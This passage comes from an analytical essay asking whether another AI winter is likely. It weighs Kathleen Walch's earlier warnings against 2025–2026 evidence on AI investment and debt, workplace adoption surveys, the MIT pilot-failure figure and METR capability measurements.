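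But a score like that applies only to the models of the time. Schmelzer told Pondering AI in 2024 that within six months a new model might do something previously impossible. In the same interview he explained why language models got sums wrong, and less than two years later leading models solved most of the research-level physics problems that Suvrat Raju had collected. A company can also expect too much of a model, because success on physics problems with definite answers doesn't show that it can complete a freelance project.

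Walch would probably reply that this is why she recommends short cycles. She advises companies to understand what AI can do now and to "know that the future might look different than today". A team that tried the latest models in every two-week cycle would notice a big improvement soon after its release.

This works for projects already under way, but not for a project the company rejected, because after a "no-go" there is no next cycle. The constant monitoring Walch calls for covers systems already in use, and is mainly meant to catch them getting worse as conditions change. She could fix this fairly easily by advising companies to keep a few dozen examples of the rejected work, agree on what a good result looks like, and try each major new model on them.

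Testing helps less with decisions that outlast the test results. A company can change its chatbot in two weeks, but it can't undo a data centre, a five-year contract or a round of layoffs that quickly. For those decisions it has to guess what AI will be able to do years from now, and frequent testing only gives it a better starting point. Investors have the same problem, since much of what they pay for is future progress. Walch's method can help a customer avoid disappointment with a product it is trying out, but it gives an investor little protection against overpaying for the company that makes it.

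## Investment, interest and research in AI since her 2022 warning

When Walch and Schmelzer asked in May 2022 whether another AI winter was approaching, they said to look for declines in investment, interest and research. ChatGPT came out six months later. By December 2026, investment was far higher, more people were using AI, and the technology was improving faster. If there is trouble, it is in how companies pay for the investment and how little many of their customers have earned from AI.

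### Investment

Estimates of AI spending differ mostly in what they count. Gartner forecast that worldwide spending would reach nearly $1.5 trillion in 2025 and pass $2 trillion in 2026, according to *We're not in an 'AI winter'* (Goldman, 2025). That includes AI built into phones and PCs, some of which people would have bought anyway. *Is an 'AI winter' coming?* (Kahn, 2025) gives an estimate of $350 billion for AI data centres alone in 2025.

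Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That was also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a total of about $250 billion that year. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 total. Some of the money goes on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but warehouses can hardly explain why spending would nearly triple in two years.

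Growth in the four companies' spending may be about to pause. They had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September, so their forecasts leave roughly $205–225 billion for the last quarter, about the same as for the third. In October Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion, but it did so because other companies delivered capacity late. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that demand for AI was strong in the same round of results.

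These companies increasingly borrow to build. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than double the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Not everybody always wins’* that AI debt, counted more broadly, had already reached about $450 billion by 1 October.

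The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is more likely to spread to another. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. The chipmaker is then partly funding its own sales growth. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer.

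In 2017 the hosts worried that the field relied on single funders. No one sponsor could stop the work today the way ARPA's troubles strained the American labs of the 1970s. The biggest spenders are also profitable. In December 2025 the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that, unlike dotcom companies, they had "positive cash flows" and were "not created on hope", according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

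Borrowing weakens that protection, because a company that keeps selling bonds has to keep persuading lenders. The $305 billion would cover about two-fifths of the four companies' capital spending if it all went towards that, though the Bank's group of hyperscalers may include more than those four. Existing bondholders can't demand their money back if they lose faith in AI, so the risk is mainly to the next round of building. The Bank expects that round to be bigger and to draw on riskier loans and private credit as well. There are now many lenders, but they all see the same company results and could lose confidence together.

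The hyperscalers have also made commitments that are hard to cancel. The Bank of England estimates their potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debts, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That is more than five times the four companies' capital spending for 2026. These commitments would probably keep construction going for a while after enthusiasm faded, which would delay a fall in investment and make it more painful when it came.

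### Interest

In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, published in November, Gallup reported that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and that 16% used it daily. Fortune reported in December 2026, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, that a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Use at work is still rising, but only gradually.

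The results of the two surveys differ less than they appear to. A count of businesses gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, while most of the people Gallup asked presumably work for larger employers. Employees can also use a chatbot even if their employer hasn't adopted AI.

Use is an imperfect measure of interest, since people can keep using a tool after losing enthusiasm for it. But it is a better indicator of an AI winter than press coverage, which turned gloomy in late summer 2025. Kahn recounted that a Bloomberg columnist asked whether the winter had finally arrived, and the Telegraph announced that the next one was coming. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* attributed this gloom to disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 and, above all, to the MIT study with the 95% figure.

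That study is weaker evidence than people take it to be because, as Wiblin pointed out, most of the companies surveyed had never piloted a custom AI tool. Reports of its main figure also differ. Kahn first wrote that 95% of pilot projects fail, and later in the same article that 95% of pilots fail to boost revenue. Cambridge Judge Business School wrote that 95% of organisations saw no measurable return.

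These are very different claims. A pilot that cuts costs without bringing in new customers fails if judged by revenue but succeeds if judged by return. A company can also run several pilots. If every company ran ten, each with an independent 5% chance of paying off, about 40% of companies would see a return from at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), even though 95% of pilots would fail.

The 40% figure is close to what companies report. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 37% of the companies it surveyed saw any effect from AI on operating profit. This is much higher than 5%, but it is more worrying for anyone selling AI, because the share had not risen after a year of better models and much higher spending. McKinsey relied on companies' own reports and counted any effect, however small.

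The early steps of Walch's mechanism have happened on a large scale. Companies bought AI with high hopes, and most can't point to a profit from it, but they mostly haven't given up. Rowan Curran, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Goldman in 2025 that his clients were recalibrating, for instance by deciding that not every employee needed an AI agent immediately. He thought the earlier expectations had been wrong: "Our thermometer was broken before." Steve Hall, of the advisory firm ISG, said that pilots that go no further are how a sensible company tests a technology before committing to it. Curran and Hall both work for firms that advise companies on technology, so they have some reason to be optimistic, but usage figures since then support them.

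### Research

On 20 November 2026 METR reported that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person would need, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

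The hosts were asking about research itself, but METR measured what research produces and did not count scientists or grants. Still, it is hard to see how progress could be this fast if research were shrinking.

The tasks are mostly software tasks, and completing one in a test doesn't necessarily save anyone time at work. In an earlier METR study, which Kahn mentions, software developers were 19% slower with an AI assistant. But scores on real freelance projects have risen too. The best result on the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

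In September 2025 a research winter looked more plausible. Researchers at Apple and at Arizona State University had argued that AI models that appear to reason are really matching problems to ones in their training data. Kahn thought their papers might set back language models as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had set back neural networks in 1969, when they proved that single-layer networks, the simplest kind, had severe limits. Most readers assumed that the limits applied to all neural networks, although some researchers were already experimenting with networks of several layers. American government funding for neural networks largely ended.

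Nothing like that has followed the 2025 papers. Fifteen months later, models can solve physics problems whose answers nobody had published, which is hard to explain as matching. The 1969 episode suggests that a winter can start without much overpromising if funders mistake the limits of one design for the limits of the field. That is much less likely while so many companies are watching the results improve.

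### Walch's change of position

In the AI Today episode *Is the Mood Turning Against AI?*, Walch and Schmelzer discussed whether people were souring on AI. The episode is undated, but it probably came out in late summer 2024, since it opened the podcast's eighth season and its artwork is filed under August 2024. Its description does not include an answer. Even if people were souring on AI, that would not be the decline in interest Walch and Schmelzer had asked about in 2022, since people can dislike AI and still talk about it constantly and use it every day.

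By February 2025 Walch was more optimistic. She told The Digital Project Manager that AI "really is here to stay" and that "we hope that we've crossed the chasm" and will not fall into another winter. Crossing the chasm is a marketing phrase for a new product's spread from enthusiasts to ordinary customers. She had already said that before ChatGPT most people used AI without noticing, in spam filters and route planners, and that ChatGPT changed this by letting everybody use it directly.

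She presented this as a hope, not a forecast. In the same interview, she still called overpromising dangerous, but she had become less confident that it would end in a winter. In the episode on the DIKUW pyramid, she and Schmelzer had thought a slowdown was inevitable at some point.

The figures for use at work support Walch up to a point, but expert systems declined despite widespread adoption. At the height of that boom, nearly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies said they had deployed them, according to Kahn. A company can say it has deployed a technology that few of its staff rely on, so the 16% of employees who use AI every day are better evidence for Walch than the 53% who use it at least a few times a year. Expert systems also had nowhere near as many users as ChatGPT, which Kahn put at about 700 million people a week in 2025.

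Walch does not seem to have returned to the subject of an AI winter since. Thinkers360's *Kathleen Walch*, a profile that lists her work up to November 2025, includes Forbes columns on leadership and on designing AI for large companies, as well as podcast episodes on healthcare and other industries. None has a title or summary about a winter. In her August 2025 column on generative AI, she described the workplace AI of a few years earlier as "more novelty than necessity", which suggests she thinks it has become a necessity. In November she still warned that companies don't ask what problem they want to solve, but she described this as a danger to their own projects.

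### Has the cycle ended?

Henry Kautz, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Third AI Summer* (2022), published before ChatGPT, that the cycle of AI summers and winters may be over. Events since then have supported that view. Hall told Goldman that 2025 was "early spring".

Kahn was less sure. He counts a separate winter for neural networks in the 1990s, so he thought a new one would be at least the fourth. The leaders of AI companies were making promises comparable to Minsky's, who said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Current systems were unreliable in unusual cases, as expert systems had been, and returns were hard to achieve. Kahn did not predict a winter and listed important differences, above all that today's funding is almost entirely private.

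Private funding protects AI from a repeat of the 1970s, when governments withdrew support, but not necessarily from a repeat of the late 1980s. By Kahn's own account, that winter happened mostly because businesses lost patience, and their money was private too. A better reason to expect no repeat is that AI systems keep improving, though this holds only while the improvement continues. An expert system that failed on unfamiliar cases in 1986 still failed on them in 1989 unless somebody wrote more rules, whereas a company disappointed by an AI agent in 2025 can try a far more capable one a year later.

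Even so, investors are nervous. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, a record net 38% said that companies were investing too much, after subtracting those who said the opposite. Stringham (2026) reported in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* that 52% thought at least one of the biggest companies building AI infrastructure would say it was cutting back by the following spring. Share prices had already fallen, but the Bank of England thought they still looked "stretched" on some measures, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026).

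A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer without stopping anybody from using AI or working on it, so it is not in itself an AI winter. It can lead to one if startups can no longer raise money and lenders refuse to finance new data centres, but use and research would also have to shrink. Even a large spending cut might not cause a winter. If the four companies spent 20% less than they plan to in 2026, they would still spend about $584 billion, more than twice the 2024 total. Their suppliers would suffer badly because those firms have expanded to meet demand that keeps growing, and some heavily indebted ones might fail.

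Kahn's comparison with Lisp machines shows how investors could lose heavily while AI did well. He pointed out that startups were building small models, some perhaps small enough to run on a phone, that do much of what the giant ones can. If that continues, much of the new data-centre capacity could be unnecessary. Its owners and their lenders would lose a lot of money, while everybody else could rent computing power cheaply.
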